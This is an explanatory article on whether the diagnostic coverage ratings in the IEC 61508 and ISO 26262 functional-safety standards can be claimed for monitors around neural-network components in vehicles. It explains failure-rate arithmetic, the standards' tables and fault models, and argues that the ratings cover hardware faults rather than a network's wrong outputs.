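# Can the diagnostic coverage ratings in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 be claimed for monitors around machine-learning components?

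## Functional safety, random and systematic failures, and diagnostic coverage

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's general standard, IEC 61508. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Both standards contain tables of diagnostic techniques, which detect failed parts in a running system. The tables rate each technique's diagnostic coverage as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%).

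Suppose a car's front camera feeds a neural network that detects pedestrians. The network sometimes makes mistakes, so an engineer adds a check on its output that slows the car down if a pedestrian's position jumps by ten metres between one frame and the next. She wants to write "90%" in the diagnostic coverage column of her safety analysis, because the standard's table has a row whose name seems to fit her check.

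Whether she may do so depends on what the 90% is a percentage of. In both standards, it is a percentage of the rate at which hardware fails. Her check has to deal with faults in the chip that corrupt the network's result, but also with cases where the network misses a person in a dark coat even though the chip and code work as intended. Below, *wrong output* means a dangerous output from a network whose hardware and code are working as built. Evidence of how many chip faults the check catches does not show how many wrong outputs it catches, or vice versa.

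### The two standards and their levels

IEC 61508 applies to safety-related electronics in general, from chemical plants to lifts. Its second part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), covers the system and its hardware and contains the diagnostic tables. A separate part covers software. The corresponding tables for cars are in ISO 26262-5, the part on hardware development.

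Both standards grade safety functions by how much safety depends on them. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the strictest), and ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D (the strictest). *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of how to verify machine learning in cars, explains that engineers assign an ASIL by listing the hazards, then judging how often people are exposed to each one, how well the driver could control it and how severe the outcome would be. So a braking function that an attentive driver can override may get a lower ASIL than the same function in a car with nobody at the wheel. A function that falls below ASIL A needs only ordinary quality management.

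The level then determines how much work the designer has to do. Some of that work is procedural, such as reviews and tests of a certain rigour, and some is numerical. Diagnostic coverage is part of the numerical work.

### Random and systematic failures

The split between procedure and numbers reflects two kinds of failure, random and systematic. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, defines a random hardware failure as one that can occur unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and that follows a probability distribution. For example, electromagnetic interference may flip a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, or a solder joint may crack after years of heat and vibration. Nobody can predict which car this will happen in, or when, but the yearly number of such failures across a large fleet is fairly stable, and ISO notes that engineers can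 predict these rates with reasonable accuracy.

A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. For example, if a programmer enters the wrong focal length for the camera, the software in every car will place pedestrians 20% too far away. Replacing the camera or the circuit board won't help, and the failure will return whenever the same conditions do. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification that takes many of its definitions from IEC 61508, adds that repair without modification will usually leave the cause in place, and that an engineer can induce the failure by simulating its cause. Neither is true of the cracked joint, which a new board fixes and no particular input triggers.

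This matters for arithmetic. A random hardware failure has a rate, and rates can be added, multiplied and compared with a target. For the other kind, IEC notes that systematic safety integrity "cannot usually be quantified precisely". The wrong focal length has no useful failure rate, because it is either in the software or it isn't. The standards therefore fight systematic failures mostly with rules about how people specify, design, review and test, and they keep the calculations for random hardware failures. (Where a network's wrong outputs belong in this scheme takes an argument of its own, after a look at the tables.)

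### Failure rates and FIT

ISO defines the failure rate of a hardware element, written λ, as the probability density of failure divided by the probability of survival:

λ(t) = f(t) / R(t)

Here f(t) is the density of failures at time t and R(t) is the chance that the element has lasted until then. Informally, λ is the chance per hour that a part that is still working will fail. These chances are tiny, so engineers count in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one failure per billion operating hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. An element with a rate of 1,000 FIT fails on average once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

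Both standards assume that the failure rate λ is constant. Survival then follows the exponential law R(t) = e^(−λt), and a working part that is five years old is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This is a fair approximation for electronics over their useful life, which IEC puts at typically 20 years or less. It is a poor approximation for valves and bearings, which wear out. For mechanical parts, IEC points to the Weibull distribution, which allows the rate to change with age. A single coverage figure also depends on the assumption, because the percentage would change from year to year if detected and undetected failures became more common at different rates as the part aged.

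The rates have to come from somewhere. In ISO 26262-5, ISO (2018) accepts three sources:

- a recognised industry handbook of failure rates;
- statistics on parts returned from the field, with a confidence level of at least 70%;
- expert judgement against criteria that the experts fixed beforehand.

Behind every entry in a coverage calculation, then, stands a physical part with some record of how often such parts fail.

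### Diagnostic coverage

IEC defines diagnostic coverage (DC) as the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic on-line diagnostic tests detect. A dangerous failure is one that stops the safety function from working when someone needs it, or makes it less likely to work. The formula is

DC = Σλ_DD / Σλ_D

where λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures, λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and Σ means adding up over the parts of the element, or over the ways in which it can fail. The definition holds, IEC adds, provided the individual components have constant failure rates.

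ISO 26262 defines diagnostic coverage slightly differently, as the percentage of the failure rate of a hardware element, or of one of its failure modes, that a safety mechanism detects *or controls*. This includes mechanisms such as error-correcting memory, which corrects a flipped bit so the car can keep driving. Under the standard, a mechanism does not effectively cover a fault that can occur at any moment if detection and reaction take longer than the fault takes to cause a hazard. For example, a check that reports a corrupted pedestrian position two seconds after the car should have braked has no coverage for that fault.

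Diagnostic coverage weights each kind of fault by its rate, so it can differ from the share of fault kinds that a diagnostic can find. An element might have 1,000 FIT of dangerous failures spread over ten failure modes, with a diagnostic that catches nine of the ten. Coverage is 60% if the missed mode accounts for 400 FIT, but 99% if it accounts for 10 FIT. Calculating coverage therefore requires a list of the element's failure modes and the rate of each, as well as knowledge of the diagnostic.

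The table below shows how much of the same 1,000 FIT remains under each of the three ratings. The last column assumes a fleet of one million cars, each with one such element and driven 300 hours a year, which gives about 300 dangerous failures a year in total.

| Diagnostic coverage | Detected (FIT) | Undetected (FIT) | Undetected failures per year in the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 600 | 400 | 120 |
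| 90% | 900 | 100 | 30 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 | 3 |

The undetected column matters most for safety, and a small change in coverage can change it by a large factor. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts undetected failures to a tenth. An engineer who claims 99% for a diagnostic that achieves 90% therefore understates the undetected rate by a factor of ten, and one who claims 90% when the true figure is 60% understates it by a factor of four.

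### Where the percentage goes next

In IEC 61508 coverage feeds into the safe failure fraction (SFF). The instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs defines this as the proportion of the overall random failure rate that results in either a safe failure or a dangerous failure that the diagnostics detect. A safe failure is one that triggers the safety function without need, such as a fault that stops a press when nobody is near it. With λ_S for the rate of safe failures,

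SFF = (Σλ_S + Σλ_DD) / (Σλ_S + Σλ_D)

The safe failure fraction, the hardware fault tolerance and the type of device together limit the SIL that a designer may claim, even if the rest of the calculation supports a higher one. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults that the hardware can have and still be certain to perform the safety function. PR electronics, another instrument maker, describes type A devices as simple, with well-defined failure modes, and type B devices as complex, such as microprocessors, so a chip that runs a neural network is type B.

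In the 2010 edition, the designer of a type B element with no fault tolerance cannot claim any SIL below 60%, but can claim SIL 1 from 60%, SIL 2 from 90% and SIL 3 from 99%. Tolerance of one fault raises each limit by one level. Type A elements have less strict limits. With no fault tolerance, they can reach SIL 1 even below 60%, SIL 2 from 60% and SIL 3 from 90%. These limits belong to IEC 61508's Route 1H. The alternative, Route 2H, sets the minimum fault tolerance according to the SIL and how often the function has to act.

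The safe failure fraction thresholds are 60%, 90% and 99%, the same as the diagnostic coverage ratings in the tables. If an element has no safe failures, its safe failure fraction equals its diagnostic coverage, and moving up one rating raises the maximum SIL by exactly one. Safe failures make the fraction higher than the coverage. If the element in the example also had 1,000 FIT of safe failures, the three coverages would give safe failure fractions of 80%, 95% and 99.5%. The SIL limits would not change, but a coverage of 80% would be enough to reach the 90% threshold.

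ISO 26262 uses the single-point fault metric (SPFM) for a similar purpose. A single-point fault is a hardware fault that by itself violates a safety goal, in an element that has no safety mechanism. A residual fault is the portion that gets past the mechanism in an element that does have one. The metric is

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

where λ_SPF and λ_RF are the rates of single-point and residual faults, and Σλ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware. Coverage enters through the residual rate, for which ISO gives the conservative estimate λ_RF = λ × (1 − DC). The reference targets are at least 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. ASIL A has none, and for ASIL B the target is a recommendation. A designer may also derive a target from a similar design with a good record.

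If the 1,000 FIT element were the only safety-related hardware and all its failures were dangerous, coverage of 60% would miss every one of these targets, 90% would meet the one for ASIL B, and 99% would meet the one for ASIL D. In practice the metric covers all the hardware of the *item*, the complete system that carries out the vehicle function, and this can hide an element with low coverage. If the same element, at 60% coverage, is part of an item with 4,000 FIT in total and nothing else contributes single-point or residual faults, the metric is 1 − 400/4,000, or 90%, which meets the target for ASIL B. ISO warns that parts with high failure rates, such as wires, fuses and connectors, can mask the effect of other parts on the metric, and suggests separate targets for each kind of hardware. At ASIL C and D, if a part has coverage below 90% against residual faults, the designer also needs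 a specific argument that those faults are improbable enough.

For designers who use its probabilistic method, ISO also offers reference targets for the probability that random hardware failures violate a safety goal. The targets for the item are below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT) for ASIL B and C, and below 10⁻⁸ per hour (10 FIT) for ASIL D. The 10 FIT that remain at 99% coverage would use up the whole ASIL D budget, leaving nothing for the camera, the wiring or the brakes. ISO cautions that these targets have no absolute significance and serve mainly to compare a new design with existing ones. The "90%" in the engineer's column is still an input to several calculations, each of which assumes it is a fact about hardware.

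### Learned components and their monitors

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. To make a network recognise pedestrians, for example, developers show it many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Borg and colleagues note that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for a reviewer to read through like source code. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI, warns that a model will be incorrect if its training data does not cover important cases.

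Inspection cannot ensure that such a component is correct, so designers put monitors around it. A monitor here is any mechanism that checks a learned component's inputs, internal values or outputs and can trigger a safe reaction. The technical report has sections on mechanisms closely related to all three kinds of monitor that later sections examine.

The engineer's own check is a *plausibility check*, which tests a value against fixed limits, physical laws or another source of information, such as a radar that should detect the same pedestrian.

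Another approach is to train two or more networks separately and compare their outputs. With two networks, or channels, a *comparator* signals a fault when the outputs disagree. With three or more, a *majority voter* can reject an output that differs from the majority and let the system keep operating. Both arrangements depend on the channels failing independently. In a *common cause failure*, one cause makes several channels fail together, and they may all produce the same wrong output, so the error may go undetected.

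The remaining kind of monitor estimates whether the network's output for the current image can be trusted. It may look for signs that the scene is unlike anything in the training data, or use the network's confidence score. If the estimated reliability is too low, the monitor may trigger a simpler fallback, such as slowing the car.

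## What the tables in IEC 61508-2 and ISO 26262-5 say

Annex A of IEC 61508-2 and Annex D of ISO 26262-5 list diagnostic techniques and their ratings. Both annexes sort the techniques by the kind of hardware under test, with separate tables for processors, sensors, communication lines, power supplies and so on. The two sets of tables are similar and share many row names. But the IEC ratings are headed "Maximum diagnostic coverage considered achievable", while the ISO heading uses "typical" instead of "maximum". The annexes also differ in how strictly they bind a designer.

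### Ceilings in IEC 61508-2

Annex A of IEC 61508-2 is normative, so anyone who claims conformity with the standard must follow it. The ratings in the annex are upper limits. A designer who uses a technique with a medium rating may claim up to 90% diagnostic coverage, and must claim less if her design achieves less.

The rating is also only one input to the claim. IEC sets out the full calculation in Annex C, which is normative too:

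1. List the components of the subsystem and the ways in which each can fail.
2. Work out what each failure would do if there were no diagnostics, and class it as safe or dangerous.
3. Assign a failure rate to each component.
4. Estimate, for each component, the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect.
5. Put the totals into the formula DC = Σλ_DD / Σλ_D.

The ratings matter only at step 4. Suppose a control unit has 600 FIT of dangerous failures in its memory, with 99% coverage, and 400 FIT in its processor, with 60% coverage. The diagnostics detect 594 + 240 = 834 FIT out of 1,000, so the unit's coverage is 83.4%, well below the memory test's 99%. IEC also expects a claim of high coverage to be supported by at least one technique with a high rating from each of the component tables.

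The calculation assumes that the system stays safe once a diagnostic has detected a dangerous fault. Detecting a fault should not improve the figure if no safe reaction follows.

### The faults behind each rating

A *fault model* is the set of faults that a designer assumes a diagnostic will face. IEC gives the minimum fault model for each rating in Table A.1. In the 2010 edition, the table's title describes its contents as the faults to assume "when quantifying the effect of random hardware failures", or when deriving the safe failure fraction. Some of its entries, slightly simplified, are:

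| Component | Low (60%) | Medium (90%) | High (99%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | Stuck-at | DC fault model; drift and oscillation | Same as medium |
| Fixed memory | Stuck-at, on data and address lines | DC fault model, on the same lines | Any fault that affects the stored data |
| Variable memory (RAM) | Stuck-at, on data and address lines | DC fault model; soft errors | Also interference between cells, and no, wrong or multiple addressing |
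| Instruction decoding and execution | Wrong coding or no execution | Wrong coding or wrong execution | No definite failure assumption |

*Stuck-at* means that a pin stays at 0, at 1 or "on", whatever the circuit is supposed to do. The *DC fault model* also includes stuck-open lines, open or high-impedance outputs, and short circuits between signal lines. (DC here stands for direct current, not diagnostic coverage.) A soft error is a flipped bit in an undamaged memory cell.

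A higher claim therefore requires detecting more kinds of fault. A check that detects only a frozen sensor signal cannot justify 90%, because the medium and high levels also include drift and oscillation. For instruction execution, the top level lists no specific faults. The phrase "no definite failure assumption" suggests that the designer cannot assume a faulty processor will fail only in certain ways.

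A diagnostic coverage claim has to satisfy both the fault model and the maximum rating for the technique. For example, IEC 61508-2 gives a high rating to several RAM tests that write patterns into memory and read them back. These tests are good at finding damaged cells, but a soft error leaves the cell intact, so the next pattern reads back correctly. A designer who relies on such a test alone has the right rating in the technique table but leaves the soft errors in the fault-model table uncovered.

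Table A.1 is a compromise. IEC explains that nobody can list every physical cause of failure in complex hardware, because it is often difficult to determine which fault causes which failure, and because the emphasis shifts from random to systematic failures when the hardware and software are complex. The second reason applies fairly strongly to a chip that runs a large neural network.

### Typical values in ISO 26262-5

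Annex D of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) is informative, so it contains no requirements. Designers must still follow the hardware metric calculation, which is in a separate normative annex. A note there allows them to base their coverage figures on Annex D if they have a proper rationale, which takes more than citing a row from its tables.

ISO describes the ratings as a starting point and gives an analytical argument and fault injection as examples of a rationale. In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce faults and count how many the mechanism catches. The resulting figure may be lower or higher than the table rating. ISO allows figures of up to 100% where the designer can justify them, for both simple and complex elements.

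A mechanism's coverage can differ from the typical value depending on how the designer implements it, how often it runs, the hardware technology and how likely each failure mode is. ISO 26262-5 leaves timing out of its ratings, and warns that a mechanism with a high rating may have much lower coverage in a particular car if it runs too rarely. For example, a memory test that runs only when the driver starts the engine may find nearly every damaged cell at that point, but it can't detect a cell that fails during the drive until the engine is next started.

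ISO also gives a formula for the effect of the failure modes. For an element with three of them,

K_DC = X × K_x + Y × K_y + Z × K_z

where X, Y and Z are the shares of the element's failures that belong to each mode (they add up to 100%), and K_x, K_y and K_z are the fractions of each mode that the mechanism covers. For sensors, ISO lists four typical modes: out-of-range values, offsets, values stuck within the range, and oscillation. The figures below are invented. They show a simple range check on two sensors that fail in different ways.

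| Failure mode | Caught by the range check | Share of failures, sensor A | Share of failures, sensor B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out of range | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Offset | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Stuck in range | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Oscillation | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| **Coverage of the sensor** | | **55%** | **15%** |

ISO 26262-5 lists the typical diagnostic coverage of a range check on a sensor as "low", or 60%. For the same check, that figure is about right for sensor A but four times too high for sensor B.

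For some elements, ISO 26262-5 gives no failure modes to put into the formula. Its Table D.1 lists the failure modes to analyse for each kind of hardware. The entry for complete electrical and electronic (E/E) systems is "No generic failure modes available", followed by "Detailed analysis necessary". The entry for actuators and other final elements is the same. The entry for a processing unit is "incorrect output", with a reference to the semiconductor part of the standard.

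### Rows that resemble monitors

Ten of the techniques have names or descriptions that might suit a monitor around a learned component. Where IEC 61508-2 has no row of the same name, the table lists the nearest one.

| Technique | IEC 61508-2 (maximum) | ISO 26262-5 (typical) | Notes in the standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure detection by on-line monitoring | Low in low demand mode; medium in high demand or continuous mode | Low for E/E systems, digital inputs and outputs, sensors and actuators; high for relays and wiring | Depends on the diagnostic coverage of the failure detection |
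| Comparator | High | High | Depends on the quality of the comparison. IEC, for electrical and electronic components: high if failure modes are mostly in a safe direction |
| Majority voter | High | High | Depends on the quality of the voting |
| Reciprocal comparison by software in two processors | High | High | Depends on the quality of the comparison |
| Diversified software redundancy on one processor | No such row | High | Depends on the quality of the diversification; common mode failures can reduce coverage |
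| Hardware redundancy, such as two processor cores in lockstep | Nearest: monitored redundancy, high | High | ISO: depends on the quality of the redundancy; common mode failures can reduce coverage. IEC: depends on the degree of redundancy and of the monitoring |
| Input comparison or voting | High | High | Only if the data flow changes within the diagnostic test interval |
| Sensor valid range | Nearest: analogue signal monitoring, low | Low | ISO: detects shorts to ground or power and some open circuits |
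| Sensor correlation | Nearest: reference sensor, high | High | ISO: detects in-range failures. IEC: depends on the diagnostic coverage of the failure detection |
| Sensor rationality check | No such row | Medium | None |

The engineer with the ten-metre check would probably choose the last row, because it has the 90% she wants and no note beside it. But that row is in ISO's table for sensors, so the 90% refers to sensor faults such as the four in the example above.

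Each rating in these tables applies to a technique used on a particular kind of hardware. For example, on-line monitoring is rated high in ISO's table for relays and wiring but low in its table for sensors. IEC rates a watchdog timer with a time window medium against faults in the program sequence and high against faults in the clock. Taking a technique's rating from the wrong table can change the estimated number of undetected failures by a factor of four or more.

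The two standards also sometimes rate the same technique differently on the same kind of hardware. A simple software self-test of a processor, with a limited number of test patterns, is rated low in IEC 61508 and medium in ISO 26262. Sending a message twice over an internal data line is rated high in IEC 61508 and medium in ISO 26262. No obvious physical difference between factories and cars explains this. The ratings look like two committees' judgements about what good engineers usually achieve, so treating 90% as a measured constant reads too much into the figure.

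Another difficulty affects the comparator and the majority voter, the rows an engineer with two or three networks would use. ISO 26262-5 rates both in its table for E/E systems, an element for which it gives no generic failure modes. If a designer claims 99% coverage for a comparator from that table, the figure is meaningful only if she also specifies the failure modes and the share of failures each accounts for.

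### Conditions in the notes

The notes give the conditions under which the rating is reasonable, but most are only a few words long and easy to skip.

"Depends on the quality of the comparison" refers largely to tolerance. Suppose two processors each calculate the distance to a pedestrian, and a comparator raises an alarm if the results differ by more than five metres. The comparator would miss a flipped bit that moves one result by three metres. If an error of that size is dangerous, which depends on the car's speed and braking, the comparator doesn't cover the fault. A tolerance of ten centimetres would catch it, but might also cause false alarms whenever the two processors read their inputs at slightly different moments. A 99% rating assumes that the designer has found a tolerance that avoids both problems.

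Under the condition on data flow, comparing two input lines gives high coverage only if the signal changes often enough within the diagnostic test interval. If one line is stuck at 0 and the correct value is also 0, the lines agree, and the comparison can't detect the fault until the correct value becomes 1.

On-line monitoring checks whether the system behaves as expected in normal operation, for example whether a switch changes state when it should. The note on this technique is close to circular, because in both standards the coverage depends on the diagnostic coverage of the failure detection. The designer still has to find out what her monitor detects. IEC 61508 sets a lower ceiling for low demand mode, which is for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. A function that does nothing for months gives a monitor little behaviour to watch. Automatic braking for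 pedestrians runs whenever the car is moving, so the higher ceiling would apply.

The notes on common mode failures concern redundancy. If a dip in the supply voltage corrupts two processor cores in the same way, their results agree and the comparison misses the error. ISO 26262-5 includes this warning for both redundant hardware and diversified software but does not specify how much the coverage falls.

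Other notes limit the scope of a rating. In ISO's processor table, a test of the configuration registers is rated high, with the note "Configuration registers only". The test may well catch 99% of the faults in those registers, but they are a small part of the processor, and it adds almost nothing to the coverage of the rest.

The combined coverage of two mechanisms depends on how much their misses overlap. If each catches 90% of failures and their misses are independent, together they catch 99%, because 10% of 10% is 1%. If they miss the same failures, the combined coverage is still 90%. ISO 26262-5 gives a high rating to one combination of three medium-rated techniques for communication lines: redundant information in each message, a message counter and a time limit. These complement one another, since a counter detects a lost message that a checksum cannot. The rating applies only to that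 combination, so a designer using a different one needs to argue separately that its mechanisms miss different faults.

### Techniques that are not in the tables

Neither standard restricts designers to the listed techniques. IEC 61508 states that its tables are not exhaustive and that designers may use other measures if they produce evidence for the coverage they claim. ISO 26262 has a clause to the same effect. An engineer can therefore claim 90% coverage for a new diagnostic that the tables don't list, provided there is evidence for that figure.

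The clauses let a designer add an unusual monitor to the list of techniques, but the evidence must still support a claim of *diagnostic coverage*, which in both standards is a share of a hardware failure rate. The clauses do not change that definition or justify counting other kinds of failure.

They also make it less important to find a matching row. Under ISO 26262, a designer needs a rationale whether or not the technique is in the table. IEC 61508 limits the coverage that can be claimed for a listed technique, but the designer still has to do the calculation in Annex C. A matching row saves some work, mainly because other engineers have experience with the technique and an assessor will recognise it.

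### Low, medium and high effectiveness

Annex A of IEC 61508-2 has a second scale of low, medium and high, in Tables A.15 to A.18. It grades the *effectiveness* of techniques against systematic failures caused by hardware design, environmental stress such as heat or interference, and mistakes in operation. This scale has no percentages.

IEC 61508-2 also uses the scale to grade effectiveness, meaning how thoroughly a designer must apply a technique if she uses it, given the SIL of the safety function. This is separate from the coverage rating, which limits how much she may claim for the technique. For on-line monitoring, the standard requires at least low effectiveness at SIL 1 and SIL 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Each entry also shows whether the technique is recommended at that level, highly recommended, advised against or given no recommendation either way.

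Under IEC 61508, on-line monitoring has low effectiveness if it checks only that a signal arrives before a time limit. It has high effectiveness if it also checks the logic of the signals and requires them to arrive within a time window. For diverse hardware, low effectiveness means two or more items of different design that perform the same function, and high effectiveness means items that perform different functions. Medium effectiveness is somewhere between low and high.

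On-line monitoring appears under the same name in both parts of the annex, so the scales are easy to confuse. An engineer may apply it with high effectiveness, according to the table for systematic failures, and then write "high, 99%" in her safety analysis, even though the coverage tables limit the technique to 60% or 90%.

In Annex B, which covers ways to avoid systematic failures during development, IEC explains why it leaves the percentages out. The effect of a systematic fault depends on when in the system's life it was introduced, and the effectiveness of any single measure depends on the application, so IEC concludes that a quantitative analysis is impossible. The 2025 draft of the next edition has a similar statement about the probability of systematic failures, but the introduction allows a designer who has met all the requirements of the standard to consider the target failure rate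 achieved. She does not have to state what share of design errors her measures would catch.

The software parts of the two standards, IEC 61508-3 and ISO 26262-6, also list techniques that resemble the monitors around learned components, at least as closely as anything in the hardware tables does. Examples are range checks on data, separately written programs that do the same job, and the "safety bag", an external monitor that stops the main program from doing anything unsafe. An engineer may find her output monitor described and recommended there, but neither part gives a coverage figure, such as 90%, for any of these techniques.

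### Current and coming editions

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current, but its successor is close. IEC circulated a draft of the new Part 2 for comment and voting in February 2025. It registered the final draft on 29 May 2026, and voting on that draft closed on 13 November 2026. In mid-November IEC still listed the new Part 2 as in development and the new software part as at the same stage. A conference abstract from exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, says publication is planned for late 2026 or early 2027. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

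An engineer who learns the present tables will find her way around the new ones. The 2025 draft keeps Tables A.1 to A.18 under the same numbers, and the headings still refer to random hardware failures, hardware components and systematic failures. The changes are mostly around the tables:

- A new clause, 7.4.12, contains requirements for diagnostic functions. The new software part refers to Part 2 for detailed requirements on software that designers use in diagnostics.
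- A new normative annex deals with the analysis of common cause failures.
- The material on semiconductors moves to a separate Part 2-1. According to exida, this runs to over 100 pages, compared with about 27 pages of such material across the 2010 edition.

Part 2-1 and the annex on common causes will affect anyone who claims coverage for faults in a chip that runs a network, or for redundant channels. IEC does not mention machine learning in its list of significant changes to Part 2.

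The ISO ratings come from the second edition of ISO 26262-5, which replaced the 2011 edition in December 2018. The revision updated the target values for the hardware metrics and added guidance on semiconductors, so Annex D now refers readers to Part 11 of the standard for the failure modes and safety mechanisms of memory.

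## Does a network's wrong output fall under the tables?

An engineer who wants to use a table rating for a monitor around a network needs the rating to hold for wrong outputs, such as the missed person in the dark coat, as well as for faulty sensors and chips. The argument that it does not has four steps:

1. A table rating is a fraction of the rate at which hardware fails.
2. The committees chose it with physical faults in mind, such as a stuck line, a drifting signal or a flipped bit.
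3. A wrong output on a healthy chip has no hardware failure rate, and there is no comparable list of faults for it.
4. So the rating is no evidence of how many wrong outputs a monitor catches.

A technique's 90% rating doesn't indicate whether it would catch 95% of a network's wrong outputs or 2%. The monitor may still be a good one, and the ratings can still apply to faults in the chip that runs the network.

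A technique's coverage of hardware faults can be far higher than its coverage of a network's wrong outputs. In dual-core lockstep, two processor cores on one chip run the same instructions, and a circuit compares their results. ISO 26262 gives this technique a high rating (99%) and describes it as very effective against transient errors and faults in the arithmetic unit. But if the network misses a pedestrian while the chip is healthy, both cores calculate the same wrong answer and the circuit finds no difference, so the coverage of wrong outputs is zero.

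This one case shows that a rating doesn't carry over automatically. A rating might still carry over for other monitors if one of the first three steps is wrong.

### Systematic failures in the hardware tables

Both standards define diagnostic coverage as a share of a hardware failure rate, which seems to settle the first step. However, some of the technique descriptions in Annex D of ISO 26262-5 mention failures of other kinds:

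- The comparator is there to detect failures "in independent hardware or software".
- Code protection adds redundant bits or a carrier signal to input and output data. Its aim is to detect both random hardware failures and systematic failures in that data.
- The configuration register test finds stuck or flipped registers, but also a wrong value that the software stored there.
- Integrated hardware consistency monitoring makes the processor raise an exception when it meets, for example, a division by zero or an instruction code that doesn't exist. ISO says its typical use is to detect systematic failures, and that it provides "low coverage for some coding errors".

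An engineer could argue from these descriptions that ISO already applies its coverage scale to design errors, and that a network's mistakes are a kind of design error. The last description supports this best, because it uses the word "coverage" for programming mistakes. IEC also applied the term to systematic failures in the 1999 final draft of IEC 61508-2, where a note to the table of measures against such failures describes the diagnostic coverage of on-line monitoring as generally low or none in low demand mode.

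But the same description also supports a good counterargument. In the processor table, consistency monitoring has a high rating (99%), with a note that limits it to illegal hardware exceptions. The description gives "low coverage" for coding errors, so the 99% must refer to something else, presumably hardware faults that make the processor attempt an illegal operation.

The row for redundant hardware leads to the same conclusion. It includes both lockstep and asymmetric redundancy, in which a dedicated processor of a different design checks the main one. ISO says that lockstep by itself "does not provide coverage for systematic errors", but that the diverse hardware in the asymmetric design covers them effectively. Both designs have the same rating, so the rating can't be a measure of how well a technique covers systematic errors.

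The stated purposes of Annex D are to support the calculation of the hardware metrics and the evaluation of safety goal violations due to random hardware failures, and to help designers choose mechanisms that detect failures of elements. The second purpose probably explains why the descriptions mention software, since a designer choosing a mechanism wants to know everything it can do. The percentages serve the first purpose, and ISO limits the objectives of both the metrics and the evaluation to random hardware failures. Even the comparator, whose description includes "independent hardware or software", belongs to a group of techniques with the overall objective of controlling failures in electromechanical elements.

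IEC 61508 rates measures against hardware faults by diagnostic coverage and measures against systematic failures on a separate scale, effectiveness. The 1999 draft lists code protection on both scales but gives a percentage only for hardware faults.

The descriptions suggest that a diagnostic from the tables may well catch some design errors, but they don't justify using 60%, 90% or 99% as an estimate of how many it catches.

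### Fault models for learned components

ISO 26262-5 gives "incorrect output" as the failure mode for a processing unit, but the stated objective of the techniques for these units is to detect failures *in* the units that lead to incorrect results. When the network misses the pedestrian in the dark coat, the processor has multiplied and added every number correctly, so the wrong output does not come from a failure in the processing unit.

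A learned component would need a fault model of its own. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the technical report that the first section introduced, deals with fault models in two places. For the hardware that runs AI, it refers readers to existing lists, such as the one in IEC 61508-2. For machine learning, clause 11.5.2 describes how to make a fault model:

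1. Describe the system and its elements.
2. Identify the failure modes of each element, for example with a guide-word method.
3. Simulate the effect of each fault, or analyse it by hand.

The clause then lists four relevant aspects of machine learning: the data sets, the model, the learning process, and the connection between the machine learning life cycle and the safety life cycle. These are places to look for faults, but the clause lists no specific faults comparable to "stuck at 0" or "short circuit between signal lines".

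A designer could write such a list herself. In a guide-word method, the team applies words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each function and asks what could go wrong. For a pedestrian detector, they might list a missed person, a position too far away, a late detection and a person mistaken for a post. The Bureau of Indian Standards also mentions a form of failure modes and effects analysis for perception systems that classify objects. The third step of the argument is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can build a fault model for a network.

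The designer doesn't know what share of failures belongs to each mode. ISO 26262's coverage formula uses these shares, and for a sensor she can get them from returned parts or a handbook. For the network, she would have to know how often it misses people compared with how often it misplaces them, with this camera and on these roads.

The shares may also change whenever the developers retrain the network, even if the camera and the chip stay the same. In ordinary software, as the Bureau of Indian Standards explains, each risk usually has its own mitigation, which engineers can test separately. In a network, new training data for one risk also affects the measures against other risks. Training that helps the network recognise people in dark coats might make it worse at recognising cyclists.

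A designer has to know what a failure is before counting failures. For a memory cell this is easy, because the bit read out should match the bit written. A learned component often has no comparable specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards explains in clause 9.2.1 that developers replace the formal specification with their choice of training data and loss function (the formula that scores the network's errors during training). The requirements are implicit in thousands of pictures, with no individual statements to check the network against. This is a significant problem for verifying the network and for estimating how uncertain its outputs are.

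One of the technical report's examples is a safety goal to detect all pedestrians on the road. It is hard to define every case that this includes, such as a person in a wheelchair, a child on a sledge or someone half hidden behind a van. Two engineers with the same recordings might disagree about which of these the network should have reported, and would then calculate different coverage for the same monitor.

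### What kind of failure a wrong output is

A network's wrong output isn't a random hardware failure. No hardware has worn out or been disturbed, replacing the chip won't correct the error, and the same input will normally produce the same mistake.

A wrong output has more in common with a systematic failure. Its cause produces it deterministically, and developers have to change the design, usually by retraining, to remove it. The Bureau of Indian Standards mostly treats AI errors this way. It says that designers need a longer catalogue of measures against systematic failures, and gives an example in an annex that goes through IEC 61508-3, the *software* part, table by table. For fault detection, the Bureau suggests checking for inputs that have shifted away from the training data and for new kinds of object or behaviour. For diverse monitors, it suggests a conventional monitor or a second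 AI component with different training. None of these entries has a coverage figure.

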